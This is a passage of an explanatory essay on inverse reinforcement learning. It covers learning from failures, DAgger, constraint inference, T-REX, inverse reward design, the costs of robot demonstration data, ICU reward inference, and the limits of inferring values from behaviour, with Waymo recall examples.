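Two months after that announcement, an empty Waymo drove into standing water in San Antonio and was swept into a creek (SFist, *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall*, 2026). The company recalled 3,791 vehicles. The regulator found that on faster roads the software could slow the car down and then drive into the water (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). Waymo issued another recall after robotaxis passed ramp-closure signs and entered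 construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over how they handled closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

None of these reports links the failures to IRL, and it is unclear whether the simulated floods were used in training. The same cars do well in more common situations. By Waymo's own figures, they are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Still, the San Antonio case shows that simulating a flood is enough only if the simulated water resembles real water closely enough and an expert or a reward determines that the car should stop.

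### Recorded failures

People who cannot safely demonstrate success near a hazard can sometimes demonstrate failure in a simulator. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended maximum-entropy IRL to use both. Each feature gets two weights, and the reward uses their sum. The success weight moves by gradient steps as usual. The failure weight has a direct formula:

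w(failure) = (count under the current policy − count in the failed runs) / λ

Suppose the failed runs bump into a person 0.9 times on average and the current policy does so 0.1 times. The failure weight on bumping is then −0.8/λ, which pushes the policy away from people. If the failed runs also reached their destination about as often as the policy does, the failure weight on reaching it is close to zero, so the learner does not avoid the destination too. λ starts large, so the failures have almost no effect at first, and it shrinks during training.

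In a simulated room with an obstacle, ordinary IRL learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle. This can happen because learning stops once the policy hits the obstacle as rarely as the expert does, however harmful a collision would be. When failed runs were added to the training data, the learned reward dropped sharply around the obstacle. Including failures still helped when the researchers increased the number of starting points for successful runs from 5 to 2,000 and kept only 5 for failures.

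The researchers also recorded 47 runs in which an expert steered a real telepresence robot politely around a person. For safety, they staged the 59 failures in a simulator, where the robot ran into people, followed them or stood too close. Learning from both sets again worked better than ordinary IRL, but the evaluation was indirect. Nobody knew the expert's true reward, so the researchers learned one reward from each set, treated these as the true rewards and generated new demonstrations from them. They did not run the resulting policy on the real robot. Staged failures, like other simulated hazards, are also limited to those someone thinks of in advance.

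### Corrections of the learner's own mistakes

DAgger, the method that nearly eliminated the steering failures in Bagnell's racing game, finds many of the relevant failures without anyone having to imagine them, because the expert corrects the learner in the states that the learner's own policy reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also tested DAgger on *Super Mario Bros.* in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so its runs never showed how to get free when pressed against one. A policy trained on those runs often got stuck in that position, and more expert runs did not help. With DAgger, the expert supplied the correct action for the positions where the policy got stuck, and the policy learned to jump free. It eventually covered about 3,000 units of stages that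 were 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

Ross and colleagues proved that the extra loss over T decisions grows roughly as uTε, where ε is the policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover in a few steps, u is small and the guarantee is much better than the T²ε of plain copying. When a mistake is irreversible, such as driving a car off a bridge, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

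DAgger suits tasks where mistakes are common and recoverable, or a simulator where crashes do no harm. An IRL method could treat the expert's corrections as extra demonstrations. But DAgger only visits states that the learner can reach during training, so a driving system trained in summer would get no corrections for icy roads.

### Rules inferred from what experts avoid

What the expert avoids is sometimes informative. *Constraint inference* assumes that part of the reward is known and looks for actions or states that this reward makes attractive but the expert never chooses. It then adds the prohibition that most increases the probability of the demonstrations, and repeats this until another prohibition would increase it only slightly.

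Suppose a driver's known reward falls by 1 for each minute she spends driving. Her main road takes 10 minutes, and a shortcut through an ambulance lane takes 8. The maximum-entropy model predicts that she uses the lane 88% of the time. If she avoids it on all 20 of her drives, the probability of her doing so under the known reward is less than one in a billion billion. If the lane is forbidden, the probability is 1, so the method adds a rule against using it.

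A strong dislike could also produce the same record. If the lane carried a penalty of 5 for her, there would still be a 38% chance that she avoided it on all 20 drives. The difference would matter if a fallen tree blocked the main road, because a driver who only disliked the lane would then use it, while one obeying a rule would not.

The inference also depends on the driver having a reason to break the rule. If the ambulance lane were a ten-minute detour, the model would already expect her to avoid it, so her record would provide almost no evidence about whether it was forbidden. The known part of the reward must also be correct, or the method will infer false rules to compensate for errors in the reward. Finally, the hazard must be present during the demonstrations, so driving records from July can't show how drivers avoid ice.

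### Rewards that reach beyond the demonstrator

A planner that uses a learned reward can outperform an expert who makes random mistakes. For example, a driver who prefers the main road in winter might still take the icy short cut one morning in ten, but a planner using her reward never would. If every demonstration has the same weakness, however, IRL learns it as a preference.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, get around this by asking for a ranking. Their method, T-REX, takes a set of poor demonstrations ordered from worst to best. It trains a neural network to predict which of two runs, i and j, ranks higher:

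P(j is better than i) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

Each R is the sum of the rewards that the network assigns to the states in a run. Because the network learns what makes one run better than another, it can give a higher score to a run that is better than all the runs it was trained on. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the learned reward.

The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained programs. The policy beat the best demonstration in seven of them. These are five of the results:

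| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

The scores somewhat overstate typical performance, since each is the best of three training runs. The most striking score, in Q\*bert, was also partly due to luck. The learned reward predicted the scores of better runs poorly, but the policy happened to find a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner, and in Hero the policy scored no points.

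T-REX can learn from rankings that contain mistakes. In a simulated hopping task, it tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairs. When paid online workers compared the Atari runs, their rankings were between 63% and 88% accurate, and the policy still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

None of this is quite a superhuman task. Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on recordings of novice human players, correctly ranked by score. It beat the best player in three of five games but failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman. For a task that nobody can do, T-REX needs people who can at least tell a bad attempt from a worse one. It also needs the trend within the demonstrations to continue beyond them. If learner drivers who go at 50 km/h rank above those who go at 20, T-REX cannot learn from the ranking alone that 150 would be worse.

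### Caution about features the designer left out

These remedies all add information about the missing situation. When no such information is available, the learner can at least recognise that its reward is unreliable there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea for rewards that a person writes by hand. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward has no meaningful value for it, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive into it.

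Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she was more likely to write a given reward if it leads to good behaviour, by her true standard, in the environment she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the resulting behaviour in the training environment)

The constant β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over true rewards. The training environment has no lava, so her choice doesn't change the uncertainty about the weight on lava, just as the July drives didn't change the uncertainty about the weight on ice.

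The robot then draws a sample of rewards from this distribution and plans for the worst of them at every step. In one approximation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the robot's behaviour under Alice's reward as a set of β expert demonstrations and run maximum-entropy IRL on them. The same cautious planning should therefore work for a reward learned from real demonstrations.

The training maps contained dirt and grass, and the test maps added 5% lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava when each terrain had its own feature. It also largely avoided lava in a harder version, where each terrain appeared only as 50 noisy numbers and none of them identified lava. All methods did much worse when a classifier first assigned every square to a known terrain. The classifier could label lava as the target, which left the cautious robot with no sign that the terrain was unfamiliar.

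Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, and the choice can reverse the decision. If ice might be anything from 10 minutes' worth of pain to 10 minutes' worth of pleasure, a planner that minimises its worst loss relative to the other road takes the icy short cut, as the previous section showed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by setting the average features of the training environment to zero. For a planner trained in July, that makes no ice the safe default. The short cut could then score as low as −18, compared with −10 for the main road, so the planner takes the main road.

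Such a robot also avoids pleasant surprises, like the giant pot of gold in the researchers' example. Their experiments relied on small maps, rewards that are weighted sums of features, and a planner that had to solve the whole task repeatedly.

On a real road, too much caution is also a hazard. SFist notes that earlier Waymo software had stopped cars in the middle of traffic because of small puddles, and suggests that Waymo overcorrected by later allowing cars to enter floods. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that a robot would eventually use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. That works for a single robot, as in their lava example, but it can fail when many robots ask at once. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many robotaxis asked their human monitors for confirmation at the same moment. SFist reports that the requests overwhelmed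 the staff and the cars stalled in traffic.

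## What expert demonstrations cost

Ordinary drivers produce demonstrations just by driving, but most other tasks require finding a qualified person, paying for their time and buying recording equipment. Some attempts will fail, and much of the work has to be repeated when the task changes. The best cost figures come from robot manipulation projects, in which robot arms handle objects. Most of these projects use behavioural cloning, but an IRL method would need similar recordings.

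### What the large datasets took to record

The usual method is *teleoperation*, in which a person steers a robot with handheld controllers while a computer records what the robot senses and does. For *DROID*, Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) collected 76,000 successful demonstrations this way, or 350 hours. This took 50 people at 13 institutions 12 months, using 18 robots. The demonstrations last 17 seconds on average, and each person recorded an average of about seven hours, roughly one working day. Much of the effort probably went into work other than recording, since each session began with moving the robot to a new scene and calibrating its cameras. About one in six attempts failed, roughly 16,000 in all.

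Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, released ten times as many hours. Their dataset, ABC-130K, contains 3,553 hours of recordings, with 134,806 demonstrations of 195 tasks. The two-armed recording station costs $8,000, compared with $30,000 for the robot used in an earlier dataset of similar size.

The largest collections of demonstrations are recorded without a robot. *RxBrain* (2026) lists a collection of over 13,000 hours that people recorded with a handheld gripper. In 2025, the robotics company Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. By April 2026, it had over half a million hours.

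A model trained on a large dataset can still need new demonstrations for a new task. The model that Allshire and colleagues trained could not fold a cardboard box. Because their operators had worked in different styles, the researchers recorded another 10 hours under stricter rules, but the retrained model still scored only 24%. They considered it prohibitively expensive to collect more such data for every dexterous task, so they used DAgger, in which the robot tried to fold the box and a person took over when it struggled. Each round took 1 to 1.5 hours, and the person's share of the recording fell from about 30% in the first round to 15% in the second. They reported that these corrections were crucial for good performance.

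### The price of one usable demonstration

These figures allow a rough estimate:

cost per usable demonstration = (pay per hour + equipment per hour) / (attempts per hour × share that succeed)

The estimate rests on five assumptions:

- The operator earns $40 an hour. This is a stand-in based on Jacobs, in *Gig workers are getting paid to film their daily chores*, who reports pay of about $80 for two usable hours of video.
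- An $8,000 station lasts 2,000 working hours, which adds $4 an hour. The lifetime is a guess.
- The operator records for half of each paid hour and spends the rest resetting objects and taking breaks. This is also a guess.
- An attempt lasts 95 seconds, the average in ABC-130K.
- 83% of attempts succeed, as in DROID.

The operator then makes 19 attempts an hour, of which 15.7 are usable, at a cost of $2.81 each. The table shows how the price changes with other assumptions. The Chinese wage comes from 钛媒体's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*, an October 2026 article about workers who earn 120 yuan a day. That is about $2 an hour for an eight-hour day at seven yuan to the dollar. The specialist's $200 is illustrative. The market price comes from the Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026), which reports that the data company Encord charges up to $1,000 an hour.

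| Source of the demonstration | Cost per usable demonstration |
|---|---|
| $8,000 station, operator at 120 yuan a day | $0.39 |
| $8,000 station, operator at $40 an hour | $2.81 |
| $30,000 robot, operator at $40 an hour | $3.51 |
| $8,000 station, specialist at $200 an hour | $13 |
| Bought at $1,000 per recorded hour | $26 |

On these assumptions, recording ABC-130K would cost about $380,000, and buying the same number of hours at Encord's top price would cost $3.6 million. The estimate leaves out rent, supervision and profit, which probably explain part of the gap.

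The average price also understates the cost of recording demonstrations in varied settings. Suppose it takes an hour to move the robot and calibrate the cameras, at a cost of $44. That adds 44 cents to each demonstration if 100 are recorded in the same kitchen. If each is recorded in a different kitchen, it adds $44, and the price per demonstration rises from about $3 to $47. Recording more familiar situations adds little coverage, so an IRL project may have to pay closer to the higher price.

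Some of the money also pays for recordings that are later deleted. Fernando Flores, who steers robot arms at Encord, can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, and he deletes the attempts in which he spills. Deleting these attempts may be a waste for IRL, because failed runs can show a learner what to avoid. Khazatsky and colleagues published their failed runs.

### Tasks that few people can perform

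For air combat, the main difficulty is finding a qualified demonstrator. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes the traditional way to build a simulated pilot. Developers interview experts, turn their answers into a conceptual model and then write the model as a set of rules. The process is laborious, and knowledge can get lost at each step.

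Demonstrations would avoid those steps, but only two of the 24 research groups in the survey used them, both with behavioural cloning. Nineteen used reinforcement learning. There are probably other reasons for this besides the shortage of pilots. Shooting down an opponent without being hit is fairly easy to write as a reward, and combat data may be classified. However, a reward for winning does not teach a simulated pilot to fly realistically. For training, realism can mean following a particular air force's doctrine and tactics, and expert pilots have opinions about exactly how to do that.

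### Telling, showing and judging

Pilots can describe some of their preferences without flying, including ones that recordings of their flying would not show. In one project covered by the survey, researchers asked 25 pilots what they wanted from simulated aircraft. The pilots considered predictable behaviour essential for basic training and wanted challenging opponents only at later stages.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) raise a general objection to IRL in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The standard method assumes that people act to get what they want, even when acting is an inefficient way to communicate it. In their example, someone who wants coffee at 8 every morning can tell a robot so in one sentence. To convey the same wish through IRL, she has to make the coffee herself at 8 for several days. Even then, her behavior may not show whether she cares about the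 hour or just makes coffee after her shower.

A person can make her demonstrations more informative by acting as a teacher. Cooperative IRL, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, treats learning as a game in which the person and the robot both pursue the person's reward, but only she knows what it is. She might make coffee at 8 on a day when she showers at 10, to show that her coffee depends on the hour rather than on her shower. Leike and colleagues object that the model assumes she can observe her own reward function, in which case she could give it to the robot directly.

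That objection also applies to instructions. As Leike and colleagues acknowledge, people are usually not aware of all their preferences, and their choices may reveal preferences that they could not list. Someone who asks for coffee at 8 does not say how full the cup should be, or that the grinder should stay off while the baby sleeps, but someone who makes the coffee shows both without thinking about them. Physical skill is also easier to show than to describe. Few people could state how much force they use on a refrigerator door, and robots still struggle to find the right amount.

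Demonstrations are also incomplete, because an expert's actions show little of her reasoning. A sensible approach is to state the parts of a goal that fit into a sentence and demonstrate the rest.

A third option is to ask people to judge behaviour. Leike and colleagues expect that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it, so non-experts can often give feedback. They note an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it.

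Comparisons can also replace dangerous demonstrations. In the icy road example, the driver can be asked whether she would accept five extra minutes to avoid the ice, without anyone having to drive on it. If she would accept at most some number of extra minutes between 0 and 10, each reliable answer can halve that range, and three answers narrow it to a width of 1.25 minutes. But each answer carries at most one bit of information, and someone has to think to ask about ice. For behaviour that is hard to describe, the learner also has to produce examples for people to judge.

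Experimental results vary widely. Leike and colleagues reproduce a test of rewards learned from human preferences in nine Atari games. The learned reward tracked the true score well in Beam Rider, Hero and Q\*bert, but poorly in Breakout, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge. T-REX had the opposite results in Breakout and Hero. The two tests measured different things, but they suggest that success in one game is a poor predictor of success in another.

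### Novices with smartphones

Where demonstrations are necessary, recruiting less experienced people can save money. *COBALT* (Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that lets people anywhere steer a simulated or real robot by moving a smartphone. Within five days, more than 50 novices in nine countries supplied most of its 7,510 demonstrations, which total over 50 hours.

The platform lets four people share one graphics processor, which cuts the computing cost from $7.67 to $1.92 per 1,000 demonstrations. These figures assume 120 demonstrations per person per hour and exclude the operators' pay, which would add $333 per 1,000 at $40 an hour. The main saving therefore comes from cheap equipment and operators who need little training.

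Collecting demonstrations by smartphone lowers their quality. In a preliminary study with 12 people, smartphone users had to restart 29% of their attempts, although practice exercises reduced restarts on every device. For training, the researchers kept only the half of the demonstrations with the shortest paths, which roughly doubles the cost of each one kept. This filter could also harm IRL, because someone who steers around a fragile glass takes a longer path, and deleting that demonstration removes the evidence that avoiding the glass matters.

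Agarwal and colleagues trained four kinds of imitation policy on the remaining data. The best one for each task succeeded in 100% of attempts at lifting an object, 94% at tidying up, 50% at assembly and 12% at a long kitchen task. On a real robot, a policy trained on 98 expert demonstrations of lifting succeeded in 13 of 25 attempts. Novices can supply usable data for short tasks, but the evidence for longer ones is weak.

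### Demonstrators of unknown skill

Instead of discarding the weaker half, a learner can estimate how good each demonstrator is. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this with a method called IRLEED. It extends maximum-entropy IRL by giving demonstrator i two parameters of her own:

P(action | state) ∝ exp(βᵢ × Q(state, action)), where Q is calculated with the reward weights θ + εᵢ

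The learner wants θ, the weights that all demonstrators share. The bias εᵢ describes how demonstrator i's idea of the reward differs from θ, and the precision βᵢ describes how reliably she picks the actions that seem best to her. The method alternates between calculating each person's policy and adjusting the parameters. The gradient for the shared weights is

∇θ = Σ βᵢ × (feature counts of demonstrator i − counts expected under her modelled policy)

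so people who act erratically have less influence.

Ordinary IRL treats all the recordings as if they came from one expert. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that, if everyone supplies the same number of recordings, the resulting policy's reward exactly equals the demonstrators' average. Suppose one driver takes the main road on 90% of winter mornings and another picks a road at random. Ordinary IRL fits the average of 70%, which lowers the estimated penalty for ice from 4.2 minutes to 2.8. A planner using the lower estimate would cross the ice to save three minutes, which the careful driver would rather not do.

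IRLEED can set the random driver's precision to zero and keep the estimate of 4.2. But her record fits equally well if she chooses carefully and counts the ice as exactly two extra minutes, which makes the roads equally good for her. Telling these explanations apart requires recordings of other choices. The practical version of IRLEED penalises large biases, because otherwise it could explain each person's choices with a separate reward and learn nothing shared. A mistake that everyone makes is therefore likely to end up in θ.

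In simulated grids with five flawed demonstrators, IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better on average than those of ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. For Atari games, the researchers combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of people. The screenshots in the human recordings differed from the simulator in colour and timing, and those recordings were almost useless alone. Adding them to the program's recordings raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Q\*bert. A standard IRL method gained about 1% at most from the same addition.

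Mixed data did not always help. In a simulated hopping task, IRLEED did worse with one good, one mediocre and one very poor run than with the good run alone. Beliaev and Pedarsani offer no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than ordinary IRL, and they examined the recovered rewards only in the grids. The method also requires labels showing which operator made each recording. ABC-130K includes anonymous operator labels, so a project of that size could try the method.

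### Video and wearable sensors

Filming people at $40 per usable hour costs one twenty-fifth of Encord's top price for robot data. The data company Micro1 says it receives over 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people (Yang, 2026, *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*). Its vice president of robotics data thinks robots probably need billions of hours. At the current rate, collecting one billion would take about 520 years. The founder of another company, Objectways, finds only about half of the submitted footage usable.

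T-REX showed that a reward that scores states can be learned without a record of the actions, so video seems to suit IRL. But ordinary video does not capture exact force, torque or grip. If a robot should avoid squeezing a glass too hard and the demonstrations don't record grip force, IRL has no direct evidence for that part of the reward. Human hands also differ from robot hands. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) notes that recordings from camera glasses often need to be supplemented with a significant amount of teleoperated data.

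Generalist's results suggest that a small amount of robot data can be enough to supplement human recordings. *GEN-1* describes a model that learned first from recordings made by wearable devices on people, with no robot data, and then from about one hour of robot data per task. It succeeded 99% of the time on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones. An earlier model, GEN-0, averaged 64% with this kind of pretraining and 19% without it. The GEN-0 comparison better measures what human recordings add, because GEN-1 also had better algorithms and practised by reinforcement learning. Half a million hours of recordings would cost $20 million at $40 an hour, but many tasks can share that expense.

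The demonstration time needed to teach a robot a new task is falling quickly. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* reports teaching a robot 1,000 everyday tasks with one demonstration each, in 24 hours of demonstrator time. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports 59% success on ten short tasks after one demonstration, and 83% after five minutes of data per task. For longer tasks, NVIDIA reports an estimate by Skild AI that one short video can be as useful as 380 hands-on examples, which could take 50 to 100 hours to collect. Skild's robot succeeded at about 66% of individual steps. If the steps were independent and the robot could not retry, it would complete five in a row about one time in eight.

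These systems learn to perform a task, which can take far less evidence than learning what the demonstrator values. A car can learn a usable route to work from a single January drive along the main road, but that drive is weak evidence of how much the driver wants to avoid ice.

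## Why demonstrations need an expert to interpret them

Even thousands of hours of recordings do not show why an expert acted as she did. Someone who knows the task has to choose the features, make assumptions about the expert's knowledge and mistakes, and judge whether the resulting reward makes sense. Intensive care is a good test of these judgments because hospitals record patients' condition and treatment in detail, but doctors also act on things nobody writes down.

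### Features and the shape of the reward

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, tried to infer what doctors aim for when they treat hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure. The two main treatments are fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A doctor who describes her goal may say only that she wants to raise the pressure, without mentioning that she also keeps the vasopressor dose low because too much can itself cause shock.

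The data came from 16,502 patients at a hospital in Boston. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez divided each stay into half-hour steps and sorted the treatments into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The records contained 18 regularly updated measurements, but the reward used only five, which the researchers chose with clinicians: blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, and blood levels of creatinine and lactate.

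Interviews also determined the form of the reward. Intensive care doctors said they think of a measurement as acceptable or concerning, not as a point on a continuous scale. The researchers therefore split each feature into low, medium and high, and gave every combination its own score. Five features produce 3⁵ = 243 combinations, which a doctor can just about inspect, whereas all 18 features would have produced about 387 million.

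This simplicity made the predictions worse. On patients not used in training, the resulting policy chose the doctors' action 64% of the time, compared with 71% for a neural network reward and 74% for behavioural cloning. Most disagreements involved high doses. The researchers suspect that doctors consider many other factors in extreme cases.

Matching doctors' actions more closely does not guarantee a better reward. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) compared two forms of reward on 9,404 intensive-care stays with hypotension. In the linear form, the reward can only rise steadily or fall steadily as a feature increases. The other form, a generalized additive model, fits a separate curve for each feature. The resulting policies matched the doctors almost equally often, 74.8% of the time for the linear form and 74.7% for the generalized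 additive model.

The linear reward favoured lower systolic blood pressure, the opposite of what the treatment is for, and scored deep coma above full consciousness. A healthy value usually lies in the middle of a range, which a straight line cannot express. Chang and colleagues think the linear model compensated by reversing the signs of other, correlated features. The nonlinear reward curves mostly agreed with clinical guidelines. For example, the reward rose once mean blood pressure passed 65 and fell again after 100.

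Copying the doctors also accounted for part of the high match rate. During the first half of training, the method held each policy close to a behavioural clone of the doctors. Without that constraint, the match rate for the curves fell to 12.9%. The curves also had faults, such as a high reward for a systolic pressure of 200 and for a heart rate of 20. These faults did not show in the match rate, but anyone with medical training could spot them on a graph.

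### Information missing from the record

Suppose a doctor treats infections with drug A or drug B. For most patients, she values A at 2 units more than B, so in the maximum-entropy model she gives A to 88% of them. She never gives A to patients who are allergic to it. Patients tell her about their allergies in person, but the record lists only the infection and the drug.

Her hospital takes many patients who cannot have drug A, so 60 out of every 100 are allergic. She gives A to about 35 of the other 40 and B to everyone else. The learner sees 35 patients on A and 65 on B, and infers

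r(A) − r(B) = ln(35/65) ≈ −0.6

The algorithm infers a reward that ranks drug A below drug B. A planner that uses this reward gives B to all 100 patients, including the 40 for whom A is the better treatment.

In a hospital where only 10 of every 100 patients are allergic, the same doctor gives A to 79 of the 100. The learner infers a difference of ln(79/21), about +1.3, and the planner gives A to everyone, including the ten it could kill. More records of the same kind would only make both wrong estimates more precise. If the records listed allergies, the learner could fit a separate weight for allergic patients and get both groups right. The existing data doesn't show that this column is missing, but a doctor who read that A was a bad drug would probably ask about allergies at once.

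Researchers who work with medical records usually have to assume this problem away. To estimate what would have happened under a different treatment, Chang and colleagues assume that there are no hidden confounders, which means that the record contains everything that affects both the choice of treatment and its outcome. In their example, very ill patients receive more aggressive drugs and also do worse, so a careless model would blame the drugs. They correct for this by giving each recorded treatment the weight

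P(treatment) / P(treatment | the patient's history)

A treatment that is unusual for a patient with that history then counts for more. This corrects for severity as far as the history records it, but not for an unrecorded allergy.

Experts can also know less than the learner assumes. In an essay on learning human values, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew this may infer that she wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective could have different preferences depending on whether they believe it works, picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects.

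### Behaviour hidden from the sensors

Sometimes part of the behaviour is missing from the demonstration. Arora (2023), in *Framework and Algorithms for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Imperfect Observations*, tested this case with a robot that watches two other robots patrol a set of hallways and then has to reach a door without being seen. The watching robot does not know where the patrollers turn around or how fast they move, and it sees less than 30% of the patrol from its hiding place.

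A learner that uses only the visible part of a demonstration can be badly misled. Suppose a driver takes the main road on nine winter mornings out of ten, but the only camera is on the icy short cut, so it records her once in ten mornings. A learner that uses only this recording concludes that she always takes the short cut. If it also has the map and knows that she reached work every day, it can work out where she was on the other nine mornings.

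A family of methods called latent maximum entropy, which Arora adapts to data that arrive gradually, makes this kind of inference with probabilities:

1. Start from a guess at the reward and find the policy that goes with it.
2. For each demonstration, consider every way the hidden part could have gone. Weight each one by its probability, given the visible part and the current policy.
3. Average the features over these possibilities to estimate the expert's feature counts:

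   estimated counts = average over demonstrations of Σ P(Z | Y, θ) × f(Y, Z)

   where Y is the visible part, Z is a possible hidden part and θ is the current set of weights.
4. Adjust the weights as in ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, and return to step 2.

The thesis reports significant improvements over the best earlier methods across its robot and simulator tests, though it covers several kinds of imperfect data as well as hidden behaviour. The estimates are also limited because the learner fills the gaps with its current predictions. If a patroller always stops to rest in a hidden corridor, the learner can detect this only from some visible sign, such as a late return, while a guard who works in the building could report it directly.

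Faulty sensors cause similar errors. In another of Arora's tasks, a person inspects onions and throws the blemished ones into a bin. When the camera mistakes a blemished onion for a sound one, the person appears to throw away good food. Arora's method uses the image classifier's confidence scores to estimate how likely each observation is to be correct, instead of treating every label as correct. This helps if those scores are reliable.

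### Good predictions from wrong values

Even a complete and accurate record of a person's behavior does not show which actions were mistakes. Researchers usually test a model of a person by checking how well it predicts what she does. Steinhardt and Evans argue that a model can pass this test and still be wrong about her values.

Someone might spend 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a small error in how it connects the work to the goal could push its accuracy below 99%. Choosing the model with the best predictions would then mean choosing the wrong values. If a quicker way to reach the goal appeared, the first model would wrongly predict that she would carry on with the boring work.

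The correct model of her purpose may not be the best at predicting the details of how she works. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect that it would be, since those details would reveal her purpose, but they point to a precedent in language technology. Models that tracked sequences of words predicted text better than models built on grammatical trees, even though linguistic theory favours the trees.

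In a small simulation of procrastination, Alice has nine days to write a paper, which takes one unit of effort, and she waits until the last day. One learner assumes that she is rational apart from random slips, so it counts each day of waiting as evidence that she doesn't care. After six days it assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she writes it, the estimate returns to roughly its starting point, because the learner now treats the whole sequence as noise.

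A second learner allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and pleasures. It never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring. But it avoids the error only because the researchers already knew about procrastination and wrote it into the model. Psychologists have documented many other biases, and someone has to decide which ones matter for a given task.

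One example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in a wide range of circumstances, but further tests of its predictions would not settle whether he actually values it. Someone who knows about addiction might still conclude that he doesn't, and that a helpful machine should not offer him cigarettes.

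### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this problem into a general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward and p is her *planner*, the rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all her skill and errors. A pair fits her behaviour if p(R) equals her policy.

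Take a driver who always avoids the icy short cut. At least four pairs fit her behaviour perfectly:

- She dislikes ice and picks the best road.
- She likes ice and reliably picks the worst road by her own standard.
- She has no preferences, and her planner produces this policy whatever the reward is.
- Her reward is 1 for whatever she does in each state and 0 for everything else, and she always takes the highest immediate reward.

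For any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. This ambiguity is worse than the one potential shaping creates, because watching the demonstrator in more environments does not necessarily remove it. If the learner assumes nothing about the planner, any policy it adopts has at least half of the greatest possible loss under some reward.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every pair that fits must contain at least about as much information as the policy. The last two pairs in the list contain very little more, so they are among the simplest. A realistic account of a person's biases and goals is longer, so choosing the simplest pair rules it out. The account with the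 opposite goals is about as long as the realistic one, because it needs only two extra minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner.

Part of this argument is informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could give the true pair the shortest description. IRL also always relies on assumptions in practice. Maximum-entropy IRL, for example, fixes the planner in advance, which rules out the driver who loves ice and always picks the worst road. Still, the result shows that the assumption about mistakes must come from outside the recorded behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

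*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how wrong the assumed planner can be before it matters, for a learner with unlimited data. By the paper's stricter standard, an error is harmless if the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Skalse and Abate prove that only three kinds of change to a reward preserve this order: potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. If a model recovers the right ranking when its assumptions hold, a wrong assumption is harmless exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for a reward altered in one of these ways.

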